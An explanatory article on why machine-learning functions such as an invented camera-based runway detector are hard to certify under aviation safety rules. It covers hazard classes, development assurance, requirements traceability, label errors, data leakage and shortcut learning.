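# Why machine-learning functions are hard to certify: the learning phase, gaps in data coverage and the limits of testing

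## How certification builds confidence in software

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Aircraft and trains need this finding before they carry the public, and new car models need a similar approval. Software now runs a large part of flight control, signalling and braking, so certification has to cover it too. Engineers and authorities have spent decades working out how to certify programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, an optimisation procedure instead produces a function by adjusting the numbers inside a very flexible formula until its outputs match a large set of examples. Whether the older methods still justify trusting such a function depends on why they worked for hand-written programs.

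Aviation has the most explicit rules, written by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a Toulouse working group of aerospace, railway and car engineers, describes these rules as layered. The top layer consists of regulations that state objectives in a few lines. For large aeroplanes, the central regulation is paragraph 25.1309, on equipment and systems. Below the regulations are industry standards that the authorities accept as ways of meeting the objectives: ARP4754A for developing aircraft and their systems, ARP4761 for safety assessment, and DO-178C for software. A manufacturer may propose and argue for another way of meeting the objectives. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the US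 version of 25.1309 to match the European version as closely as the agency thought possible, so one description mostly covers both.

Railways and cars follow the same logic but have different institutions. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, and the authority relies on the assessor's opinion. The standard for railway software is EN 50128. Rules for cars are looser. According to Delseny and colleagues, no authority certifies individual pieces of equipment, but the vehicle model as a whole must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software.

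### From hazards to target rates

A safety assessment starts with what the machine does, before anyone decides how to build it. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the aeroplane's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft down. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions.

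Engineers then judge how bad each failure would be for the aeroplane, the crew and everyone else on board. They consider what would make it worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and what would reduce its effects, such as a second system that does the same job. They assign each failure to one of five severity classes, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
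| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, a little more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

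A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would happen about nine times over that period. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.09, so most such fleets would never experience one.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British authority in the 1960s estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faults in the design of systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such accidents together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

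Both inputs were rough guesses. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns that the rates do not predict how many accidents will happen. It also warns that a calculated result below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur, and that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

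### Why rigour stands in for a failure rate

For hardware, engineers can work with the target rates directly. Airlines have run many thousands of similar pumps and circuit boards, and their records show how often these parts fail. If two independent channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in an hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. Safety analysts build trees of such calculations, from single components up to the loss of a function.

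Engineers can put failure rates for hardware into a fault tree, but they have no comparable rates for software. ISO 26262 distinguishes random failures, which occur only in hardware, from systematic failures, which occur in both hardware and software. A program fails because its developers handled some situation wrongly, not because it wears out, and every copy will fail each time that situation arises. The failure rate therefore depends on how often the situation arises, but nobody knows which situation it is, because developers correct the mistakes they know about. Duplication helps little, because two computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same time. The FAA therefore lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the common causes that can defeat redundant channels.

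One could run the finished program and count its failures, but at the rates in the table this would take too long to be feasible, so the industry does not try. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) state in *AFE 87*, the report of a project with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organizations, that safety assessments treat the software's contribution only qualitatively and give no figure for its reliability.

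The FAA defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The agency relies on it because engineers used to find mistakes in simple systems by testing them exhaustively, but in a complex system they may be unable to list all the states, or there may be too many to test. The severity of a failure determines how rigorous the development must be, on a scale of development assurance levels (DALs) from E, the least demanding, to A. Under ARP4754A, engineers first assign a level to each function of the aircraft. They then assign one to each item of hardware and software, after allowing for redundancy and other protection in the architecture. Railway and car engineers use safety integrity levels for much the same purpose.

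This reasoning has a gap, because no one has shown that a level B process yields software that fails less than once in ten million hours. Redman and colleagues call it an implicit assumption that the level, and the work that comes with it, is enough to keep software design errors from contributing to the hazards. They think the assumption is arguably justified for conventional software, because the techniques have proved very effective at limiting such errors. The support for it is a track record from programs of a particular kind, developed in a particular way.

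### From requirement to code and back

Engineers often draw the development process as a V. They work down the left side from the functions of the aircraft to requirements for each system, then to requirements for the software, a design, and finally code at the bottom. They work up the right side by testing single pieces of code, then the assembled software, then the system, then the aircraft, and they compare each result with the requirements at the same level on the left. Throughout the process, they check whether the requirements are correct and complete for the intended use (validation) and whether the product meets them (verification).

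Suppose a requirement states that a horn must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is not locked down. The programmer writes one line that compares the height with 500, checks the gear and switches on the horn. The tester derives tests from the requirement, without looking at the code. The horn should sound at 499 feet with the gear up, and stay silent at 501 feet with the gear up and at 499 feet with the gear down. Three or four such tests are reasonable for all the heights at which an aircraft can fly because the code makes a single height comparison, so 600 feet and 6,000 feet take the same path through it. Testers call such a group of inputs, which they assume behave alike, an equivalence class.

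The requirement-based tests also include abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* mentions equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. For the horn, one such condition might be a height sensor reporting minus 3,000 feet.

Suppose the programmer added a branch that silences the horn whenever the flaps are up. All the tests use flaps in the landing position, and all of them pass. The tester then measures structural coverage, which is the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised, and finds that the branch never ran. Someone has to explain why the branch is there. To make this possible, developers maintain traceability, which means they document links in both directions between every requirement and the design, code and tests that answer it. The silencing branch can't be traced to any requirement.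 Either the requirement is missing and the team must write and validate it, or the team must remove the branch. If the branch had answered a proper requirement, the coverage gap would instead have revealed a missing test.

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, stress that the link has to work in both directions, so that developers can justify each line of embedded code by a requirement. Redman and colleagues explain that tests derived from requirements, together with a design that reviewers can inspect, support the claims that the software does what its makers intended and that it does nothing else. The second claim is harder to support by testing alone, since testers tend to look for the behaviour they expect.

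Most current standards use what Delseny and colleagues call process-based certification, in which the completed process itself serves as the assurance that the product complies. They contrast it with property-based certification, in which the applicant shows, by any means, that the product has certain properties. It is difficult to prove that the chosen properties cover everything that matters for safety, and Delseny and colleagues found no consensus on a set that does.

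### Three meanings of "confidence"

The FAA's phrase "an adequate level of confidence" refers to assurance confidence, which is the justified belief, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. It does not mean statistical confidence. The evidence includes review records, test results, analyses and service history. People weigh it by judgement, and nobody has a good way to quantify the resulting confidence. Redman and colleagues, drawing on a NASA investigation by Graydon and Holloway, conclude that the industry still lacks an accepted, credible method of arguing claims about confidence, and they expect this to slow the introduction of machine learning.

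Statisticians use the word for something much narrower. A confidence level states how often a procedure for computing a bound gives a bound that holds. Vidot and colleagues give an example from learning theory. Let r be a model's error rate on all possible data, which no one can observe, and let r̂ be its error rate on a finite sample S. A typical result then has the form

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

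where the margin ε depends on the complexity of the model, the size of the sample and δ. With δ = 0.05 the confidence level is 95 per cent: if analysts drew fresh samples again and again, the true error would lie within the margin for at least 95 samples in 100. How useful the bound is depends on ε. An analyst may be able to say with 99 per cent confidence that a model errs on fewer than 30 per cent of inputs, and no one would put that model in a cockpit.

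The model may also compute a confidence score for its output, for instance "runway, 0.98". This score does not necessarily mean that 98 per cent of such outputs are right, and it can be high even when the output is plainly wrong. Scores are useful as evidence only after someone has compared them with outcomes.

In safety engineering, an assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety argument. If nobody has tested a landing aid in snow, there is a deficit even if the aid works perfectly in snow. More evidence can close the gap, and so can a rule against using the aid in snow. A deficit differs from a defect, which is something wrong with the product itself. A product with no defects may still be impossible to certify because too many deficits remain.

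### A function learnt from examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that certification specialists have mostly chosen to tackle first. It starts from examples with known answers. Delseny and colleagues write the data as pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as an image, and uᵢ is the label, the correct output for it. Developers choose a family of functions h_θ whose behaviour depends on parameters θ, numbers that they leave open. They also choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For n examples with a single number as output, a common choice is the mean squared error:

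L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (h_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ)²

In the learning phase, an optimisation procedure works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The learning phase also includes the choices people make about which data, family of functions and loss to use, and when to stop.

A neural network is one such family. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and computes, in one widespread design,

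max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the bias b are the parameters. If the network didn't replace negative sums with zero, all its layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and it could represent little of interest. One unit that takes in every pixel of a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 weights and a bias, and nobody picks any of them by hand.

Developers split their labelled data into three parts before training. The optimisation procedure uses the training data to set the parameters. The developers use the validation data to compare versions and to tune the settings that the procedure does not set, such as the number of layers. Vidot and colleagues describe this work as going back and forth between the training and validation data. Developers keep the test data aside until the end, because examples that have influenced a choice no longer give an impartial measure of the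 result. This use of "validation" is unrelated to validating requirements. Redman and colleagues instead call the parts training data, test data for checking the trained model, and verification data for checking the executable code on its target hardware.

After the final check, the developers freeze the model so that its parameters don't change in service. Redman and colleagues expect most early safety-critical uses to take this form. If a model kept learning in service, they warn, the manufacturer would lose track of which version was flying, new behaviour could appear that nobody had assessed, and crews could not train for a changing system. They recommend that manufacturers collect data in service, retrain on the ground, and certify the new version before deploying it. A frozen model performs a fixed calculation, and in that respect it resembles ordinary software.

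### The runway finder

The running example is an invented function. A camera in the nose of an airliner captures the view ahead during the approach, and a frozen neural network reports where in the image the runway lies, or that it detects none. The images are greyscale, 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 levels of brightness. The network processes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Vidot and colleagues also use runway detection as an illustration. It is a natural choice because pilots do it by eye and no one has an exact formula for it.

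The hazard assessment has to consider two failures. The function may stop producing output, in which case the crew notices and uses other instruments. It may also report a runway in the wrong place without warning, and the aircraft may then follow the report close to the ground before anyone catches the mistake. If the engineers class this misleading output as hazardous, the limit is 10⁻⁷ misleading outputs per hour of use, and the function gets level B unless the architecture offers further protection.

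The limit in the example is set per hour of use because the function runs for only a few minutes of each flight. The FAA does not let a manufacturer average a risk of this sort over hours in which it cannot arise. At 36,000 images an hour, the limit is one misleading output in 360 billion images.

If the runway finder were a conventional program, the argument for approving it would consist of six premises.

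1. Requirements state the intended behaviour. People can write down, correctly and completely, what the software must do in every condition that it will meet.
2. Every part of the design traces to a requirement, so behaviour that nobody requested shows up as code with no requirement behind it.
3. Development faults are human mistakes, such as a misread requirement or a comparison the wrong way round, and other people can catch them in review.
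4. Chosen tests stand for the inputs that nobody tests, because the inputs in an equivalence class take the same path through the code.
5. Code coverage exposes what the tests missed.
6. Nobody therefore needs to measure a failure rate: work at the rigour of level B gives enough assurance confidence that design errors will not cause the hazard.

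## When examples take the place of requirements

Premises 1 and 2, on complete requirements and traceable designs, hold for the landing-gear horn because engineers can turn its purpose into code in two steps. They first refine "warn a crew that is about to land with the wheels up" into "sound the horn below 500 feet if the gear is not locked down". A programmer can then code the second sentence without deciding anything else. Software engineers call a sentence this specific a low-level requirement.

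The runway finder starts from an equally short requirement, which is to report where the runway lies in the image or that there is none. An engineer might refine this by describing a runway as a pale strip whose two straight edges converge towards the horizon, but would then have to add a sentence for each exception, since wet asphalt is dark, snow can cover the edges, and a motorway fits the same description. Someone would also have to define words such as "edge" in terms of pixels, and no condition on a particular pixel holds for all runways and for nothing else. A brightness of 180 in one pixel may come from concrete at noon, a cloud or a wet field. If the nose of the aircraft moves by half a degree, most of the pixels change although the runway is still in plain view.

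When examples replace requirements, a system lacks what Delseny and colleagues call specifiability, the ability to describe what it should do, how safely and in what surroundings. Their example is a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", which needs a definition in turn, and so on without end. They concede that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, but it matters more in machine learning because the concept, here a human, is so far removed from the data, an array of pixels.

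A formula by Zave and Jackson, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning, helps to locate the gap:

D, S ⊨ R

R is what the stakeholders want, S is what the machine must do, and D is a set of assumptions about the world that hold with or without the machine. Together, D and S must guarantee R. For the horn, D contains only the assumptions that the height sensor and the gear sensor work. For the runway finder, R is about a strip of concrete and S can only be about pixels, so D would have to contain every fact that connects the pixels to the concrete, in every condition. If D is incomplete, the system may fail R even though S looks correct.

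### What a labelled image requires

Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions. Vidot and colleagues describe this as a bet that the data will supply what the written requirements leave out. On this view the labelled data set takes the place of the detailed requirements, and Delseny and colleagues argue that engineers must treat it as part of the specification. Each labelled image is in effect a small requirement to report particular coordinates for that image. Such a requirement is precise and testable, but it covers only one input.

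Suppose developers also trained the horn on examples, all with the gear up, in which it sounds at 300 and 400 feet and stays silent at 600 and 700. Any threshold between 400 and 600 feet fits all four examples, and so does a function that sounds at 300 and 400 but falls silent at 350. The written requirement set the threshold at 500 feet. With examples, the result depends on the family of functions, the loss and when the optimisation procedure stops. More examples near 500 feet would narrow the range, because height is a single number. But two runway images can differ in 65,536 numbers, and nobody knows which of the images in between matter.

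A data set also binds the product less strictly than a requirement does. If a program breaks one requirement, it has a defect. The learning phase only lowers the average error over all the examples, and developers normally accept a model that still gets some of them wrong. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, uses a small public network that estimates how far an aircraft on the runway is from the centre line and which way it is heading. Its developers trained it on 179,327 simulator images, a quarter of them taken at night, which was as large a share as any other condition had. On test images its squared error was still 15.7 at night, at least four times the error in the morning, in the afternoon or under overcast skies, which ranged from 2.7 to 3.7.

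If data are requirements, someone has to validate them, because a wrong label is a wrong requirement. A reviewer can check the horn's requirement in a minute, but checking the labels in that simulator set would take one person about 500 hours at ten seconds per image. Some labels also depend on unwritten decisions, such as whether a closed runway with a large cross painted on it still counts as a runway. If two annotators decide differently, the specification will contain contradictory requirements.

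### Why no weight traces to a requirement

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics companies, point out that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits how well they can trace requirements to the implementation. Even small networks have this problem. The one that Paul and colleagues use takes 128 pixels as input and has three further layers of 16, 8 and 8 units before its two outputs, for a total of 2,290 weights and biases. A reviewer could read them all in an afternoon and still not know which ones deal with night conditions.

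Training adjusts all the weights together, so no weight can be traced to a single example, let alone to a written requirement. The same function can also be computed with the weights in a different order, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. The weight in a given position can differ between these orderings, so its value has no meaning on its own.

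Delseny and colleagues mention one way around this, which is to declare the weights themselves to be requirements. The code that runs the network then traces perfectly to those requirements, since programmers write it to carry out exactly those multiplications. But the weights do not trace to the higher-level requirement, "find the runway". In aviation, a requirement that comes from a development decision and has no parent is called a derived requirement, so the weights would be derived requirements. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, notes that under standard practice safety specialists analyse all derived requirements. A specialist can judge how safety is affected if a horn sounds at 600 feet instead of 500, but nobody can say how it is affected if weight 1,207 is 0.31.

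If the runway finder tends to miss runways at dusk, a reviewer won't find a stray branch in the code like the one that silenced the horn. The reviewer also can't match each requirement to the part of the network that implements it. The fault is harder to repair, too, because developers have to retrain the network, which may change every weight, whereas a programmer can delete a branch and leave the rest of the code alone.

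Some traceability remains in another form. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance asks developers to document how each version of a model came about, from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed model. An investigator can use these records to look for the cause of a fault. But the records cover only the model's history, so a reviewer will not find the reason for any part of the model in them.

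How much is lost when examples replace requirements also depends on the technique. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of questions, and Delseny and colleagues observe that these can be written out as a complete set of low-level requirements. Reviewers can then check whether each question makes sense. But in the same white paper, Delseny and colleagues rate neural networks as the technique that works well on inputs as large as images.

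### The Overarching Properties

If the usual documents do not fit, an authority could ask for certain properties instead. An FAA workshop in December 2015 began the work that led to the Overarching Properties, three properties that together should be enough to approve any product on an aircraft. Holloway, who works at NASA, explains them as follows.

- Intent: the record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including safety specialists and regulators.
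- Correctness: the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has "no unacceptable impact", meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

The working group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because engineers bring their own definitions of them. The record can therefore take any form and could include a data set. The innocuity property exists because real products contain things nobody asked for, such as unused functions in a reused component. Holloway stresses that the text is not official guidance and that the working group has assumed but not yet demonstrated that the three properties are sufficient.

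Paul and colleagues applied the properties to a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Their requirements show the break described above. At the system level, the equipment shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line. One level down, the network shall compute that angle from a filtered image. At the lowest level, the training data shall include all known variations in the input that can affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. The first two requirements state what the function must do, but the last states what the data must contain. The team classes the last requirement as derived and does not assess whether it is a good one, which they treat as outside the scope of the study.

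A team can partly show intent by validating the written requirements, checking labels and comparing the data with the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Completeness is hard to show because no list exists of all the ways a runway can look. Correctness is easier to support, since developers can test the network on data not used in its development. But Paul and colleagues regard occasional wrong outputs on normal inputs as expected behaviour for a network, so the record has to allow some rate of error and the claim of correctness becomes statistical.

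Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can separate the parts of a network that the record requires from those it does not. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way in which the network could contribute to a hazard, and to counter each one in the requirements for the network or for the equipment that uses its output. In their design, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. They conclude that no part of the network can then do unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list of failures is complete, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove for real-world systems. The disagreement rule would also miss an error that all three networks made in the same way, such as misreading the same shadow. The study provides the structure of an argument, but anyone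 building such a system would have to find the evidence for it.

### When to stop revising the specification

In conventional projects, too, developers go back and forth between what users need and what a solution can do. Experiments have shown that training can add behaviour nobody requested, which complicates this process. Suppose reviewers find that the runway finder reports long, straight canals as runways. The team could add a sentence about canals to the specification and canal images to the data, accept the behaviour because there are no canals near the airports concerned, or reject the model.

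Delseny and colleagues list as an open challenge how to identify the behaviour that training has added, add it to the specification, assess its effect on safety, and accept or reject it. The later steps all depend on the first, and neither trace links nor reading the weights would have revealed the canals.

The white paper also asks what criterion could end the cycle of review and retraining, but doesn't propose one. After the team retrains with canal images, it has a new function, possibly with new additions, and the review starts again. In the horn's program, the list of code without a requirement gets shorter with each correction, and the work ends when the list is empty. A network has no such list, so when a round of review finds nothing, there may be nothing left to find, or the reviewers may have run out of ideas.

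### Statistical and opaque parts already in service

One can object that this holds machine learning to a standard that certified aircraft do not meet, since they already carry components that work statistically or are too complex to inspect fully. Delseny and colleagues examined three cases in which authorities accept such components.

Navigation systems use Kalman filters, which combine a prediction with a noisy measurement. For a single quantity, with prediction p, measurement z and variances P and R that express how uncertain each one is, the estimate is

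x = p + K(z − p), where K = P / (P + R)

If the filter predicts a height of 1,000 feet with variance 4, and the sensor reports 1,010 feet with variance 16, then K is 0.2 and the estimate is 1,002 feet. Like a machine-learning function, the filter depends heavily on empirical numbers, provides an estimate of its own quality with its output, and cannot be shown to work by checking the code alone. Authorities accept it based on mathematical demonstration and tests. For positioning systems, the standard DO-229 prescribes the type and number of tests.

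But a Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of the moving aircraft. Each of its numbers has a meaning, so an engineer can compare the measurement noise covariance, R, with the sensor's data sheet. The tests in DO-229 rely on precise statistical knowledge of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere, and no one has comparable knowledge of how runways appear in images. If the industry followed this precedent, it would also need a separate standard for each learnt function.

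Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take to finish. It is hard to calculate on modern processors, so engineers estimate it statistically. This precedent shows that statistical inference can support a claim about a safety-critical system. However, the processor is not strictly a black box, and engineers back the statistics with analyses of the hardware and software. They can also measure a running time directly, whereas someone has to supply the right answer for every runway image.

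The off-the-shelf processor is the closest match to a machine-learning function in opacity, since it is so complex that engineers treat it partly as a black box. They gain confidence from its long and widespread service, in phones and home appliances as well as aircraft, and from a falling rate of newly discovered faults. Its instruction set strictly defines the operations software can use, and every test of software on the processor also tests the processor. A runway finder has no such record because it does one job on a few aircraft, and its inputs depend on the weather and the landscape, which are not so strictly defined. Retraining arguably makes it a new component with no service record.

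The objection shows that neither statistics nor opacity rules out approval. But in each case engineers have some other knowledge to rely on, and they would have to build up such knowledge for the runway finder.

### Attempts to specify learnt functions

Some recent work tries to write requirements for measurable properties. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The agency expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for each system and show that the deployed product meets them. To check coverage, an engineer can state the valid range of each input if the function takes a few numbers, but must first define which arrays of pixels are valid if it takes images.

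Researchers who try to prove properties of networks face the same problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a specification should cover only realistic inputs, but these usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers usually specify a small region around each training example instead. Data sets can contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to write into a specification, so the paper calls for a language that can refer to an external data set. That would make the specification easier to write, but it still wouldn't cover inputs outside those regions.

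Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, starts from what experts already know about causes. For the runway finder, a causal model might record that approach lights often appear next to runways but do not make something a runway. The data would then have to include runways without lights and lights without a runway. This makes the data traceable to a reason again, though not the weights. Knauss presents the method as a vision, and evidence for methods of this kind is still limited. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that conventional specification techniques transfer poorly to machine learning and that few researchers have properly evaluated the alternatives.

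*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes specification as a persistent bottleneck, because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated expectations. It proposes using large general-purpose AI models to draft requirements from this material, then testing the drafts with formal checks, experiments and human review. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a draft captures what people want from the system.

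## Faults that the learning phase introduces

Premise 3 claims that development faults are human mistakes and that other people can catch them in review. Both claims hold for the landing-gear horn, where a reviewer can read the comparison with 500 feet and check it against the requirement. A colleague can review the runway finder's training script in the same way and may well notice a wrong line, because the script is ordinary code that loads the images, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. But the network can still be unsafe even if every line is right, because its behaviour also depends on the images, the labels and a long calculation whose outcome nobody can predict by reading the script.

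### Process faults and residual error

Delseny and colleagues follow Laprie, a researcher on dependable computing, in defining a fault as the established or supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may later make the system fail. A file that attaches labels to the wrong images clearly fits this definition. A single wrong output may not have such a cause, because a network can be wrong on some inputs even when everyone has done their job properly.

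The white paper distinguishes three sources of this unavoidable error. Let f be the perfect runway finder, which nobody knows how to write down. Let h* be the function closest to f in the family that the developers have chosen, ĥ the best function they could get from their training data, and h′ the function that the optimisation procedure actually finds. If d measures how far apart two functions are, then

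d(f, h′) ≤ d(f, h*) + d(h*, ĥ) + d(ĥ, h′)

because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The approximation error, d(f, h*), arises because the family may not contain the perfect function. The estimation error, d(h*, ĥ), arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The optimisation error, d(ĥ, h′), arises because the procedure may stop at a function that no small change would improve, although a better one exists elsewhere.

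Together these make up the residual error of a correctly trained model. A process fault, by contrast, is a mistake that the developers could have avoided, and they can correct it and retrain. They can only measure residual error, reduce it with more data or a better family of functions, and design the rest of the system to tolerate what remains.

Engineers can't tell from one wrong output which kind of problem caused it. If the runway finder misses a wet runway, annotators may have mislabelled wet runways, or the image may be one of the few that any sound model of this type would get wrong. The pattern across many errors helps a little in telling these apart. If the model makes 100 errors on the test set, scattered over all conditions, residual error is a plausible explanation. If 60 of them come from one camera, engineers should check that camera's data for faults.

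### Collecting and labelling the images

Labelling millions of images by hand is slow, so a team might automate it. The aircraft records its position with each image, and a program computes where the surveyed corners of the runway should appear. If the position record lags half a second behind the camera, then at an approach speed of 70 metres a second, each label describes the view from a point 35 metres further back. The optimisation procedure will reproduce this shift because doing so lowers the loss. The test labels contain the same shift, so the test score will be excellent despite the error.

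The geometry in the labelling program is correct, so a reviewer who reads the program will not find the fault. Finding it requires comparing the labels with an independent measurement, such as corners marked by hand on a few hundred images.

People also make mistakes when they label data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how often this happens in the test data of ten public collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm compared each label with the output of a model that had not seen that example in training, and flagged the examples where the two most clearly disagreed. The team then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

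They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15 per cent in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent in a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or nearly 6 per cent. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples the algorithm had not flagged.

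Not all of these were careless mistakes. For 1,428 of the rejected ImageNet labels, most workers agreed on the algorithm's proposed alternative. For the others, they saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree. Some of those cases may depend on labelling decisions that nobody wrote down, as with the closed runway that has a cross painted on it.

A flawless model would score 96.7 per cent on a test set with 3.3 per cent wrong labels, but a model with real faults could get the same score. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the patterns in the annotators' mistakes. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet, but if mislabelled images had been 6 per cent more prevalent, an 18-layer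 network would have outperformed the 50-layer version on the corrected labels.

An aircraft manufacturer would presumably take more care than the people who assembled public collections, and the low figure for MNIST suggests that a simple task and careful work help. The flagging algorithm can also spare people up to about 90 per cent of the checking. However, it flags examples where a model's output differs from the label, so it would probably miss the half-second lag, which the model reproduces. It also raises false alarms, such as one for a correctly labelled photograph taken from inside an aeroplane, looking out at a runway.

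### Splitting the data

A test set measures how well a model performs on new images only if the test images are new. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and correct outputs that arises from the way people collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship is absent in real use, so the test score is usually too high.

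The runway finder is prone to this fault because its camera takes ten images a second, and neighbouring images are almost identical. If the team assigns images at random, with 80 per cent going to training, each neighbour of a test image has a 0.2 probability of being outside the training set. The probability that both are outside it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. So about 96 per cent of the test images have a neighbour in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, and a model could do well on the test mostly by memorising the training images.

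Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only known cases and do not show how common leakage is overall. One entry, a review of satellite imaging, is close to the runway finder. It examined 17 papers, and in all 17 the training and test data were not independent.

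In a case study, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars. Complex models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. In some of the papers, missing values in the training and test data had been filled in together, so information from one had entered the other. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

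A code reviewer is more likely to find the leakage than a reader of the finished paper, because the reviewer can see the line that splits the data at random. But the line has no coding error, and a random split would be the right choice if the images were unrelated. To recognise the problem, the reviewer has to know how the aircraft collected the images. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a questionnaire of 21 questions in which developers justify the absence of each known type of leakage.

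The usual remedy is to keep related examples on the same side of the split. Which examples must stay together depends on what the manufacturer claims. If it claims only that the function works at the 20 airports in its data, it can assign each whole approach to either training or testing. If the claim covers other airports, the manufacturer has to keep all data from some airports out of training. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the general problem as hard because developers often don't know which examples depend on each other.

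### Choosing the model and the loss

Within the learning phase, the choice of loss function comes closest to premise 3. With squared error, one output that is 100 pixels off counts as much as 100 outputs that are 10 pixels off. With absolute error, it counts only as much as 10 of them. Absolute error therefore penalizes rare large mistakes less relative to small ones, and the large mistakes may be the ones that endanger the aircraft. A software reviewer will see a correctly coded formula either way, but a safety engineer can compare the formula with the hazard assessment and object.

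Reviewers cannot tell from the training formula which features of an image the network will end up using. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it works on test data resembling the training data but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the team moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had used their location and ignored their shape.

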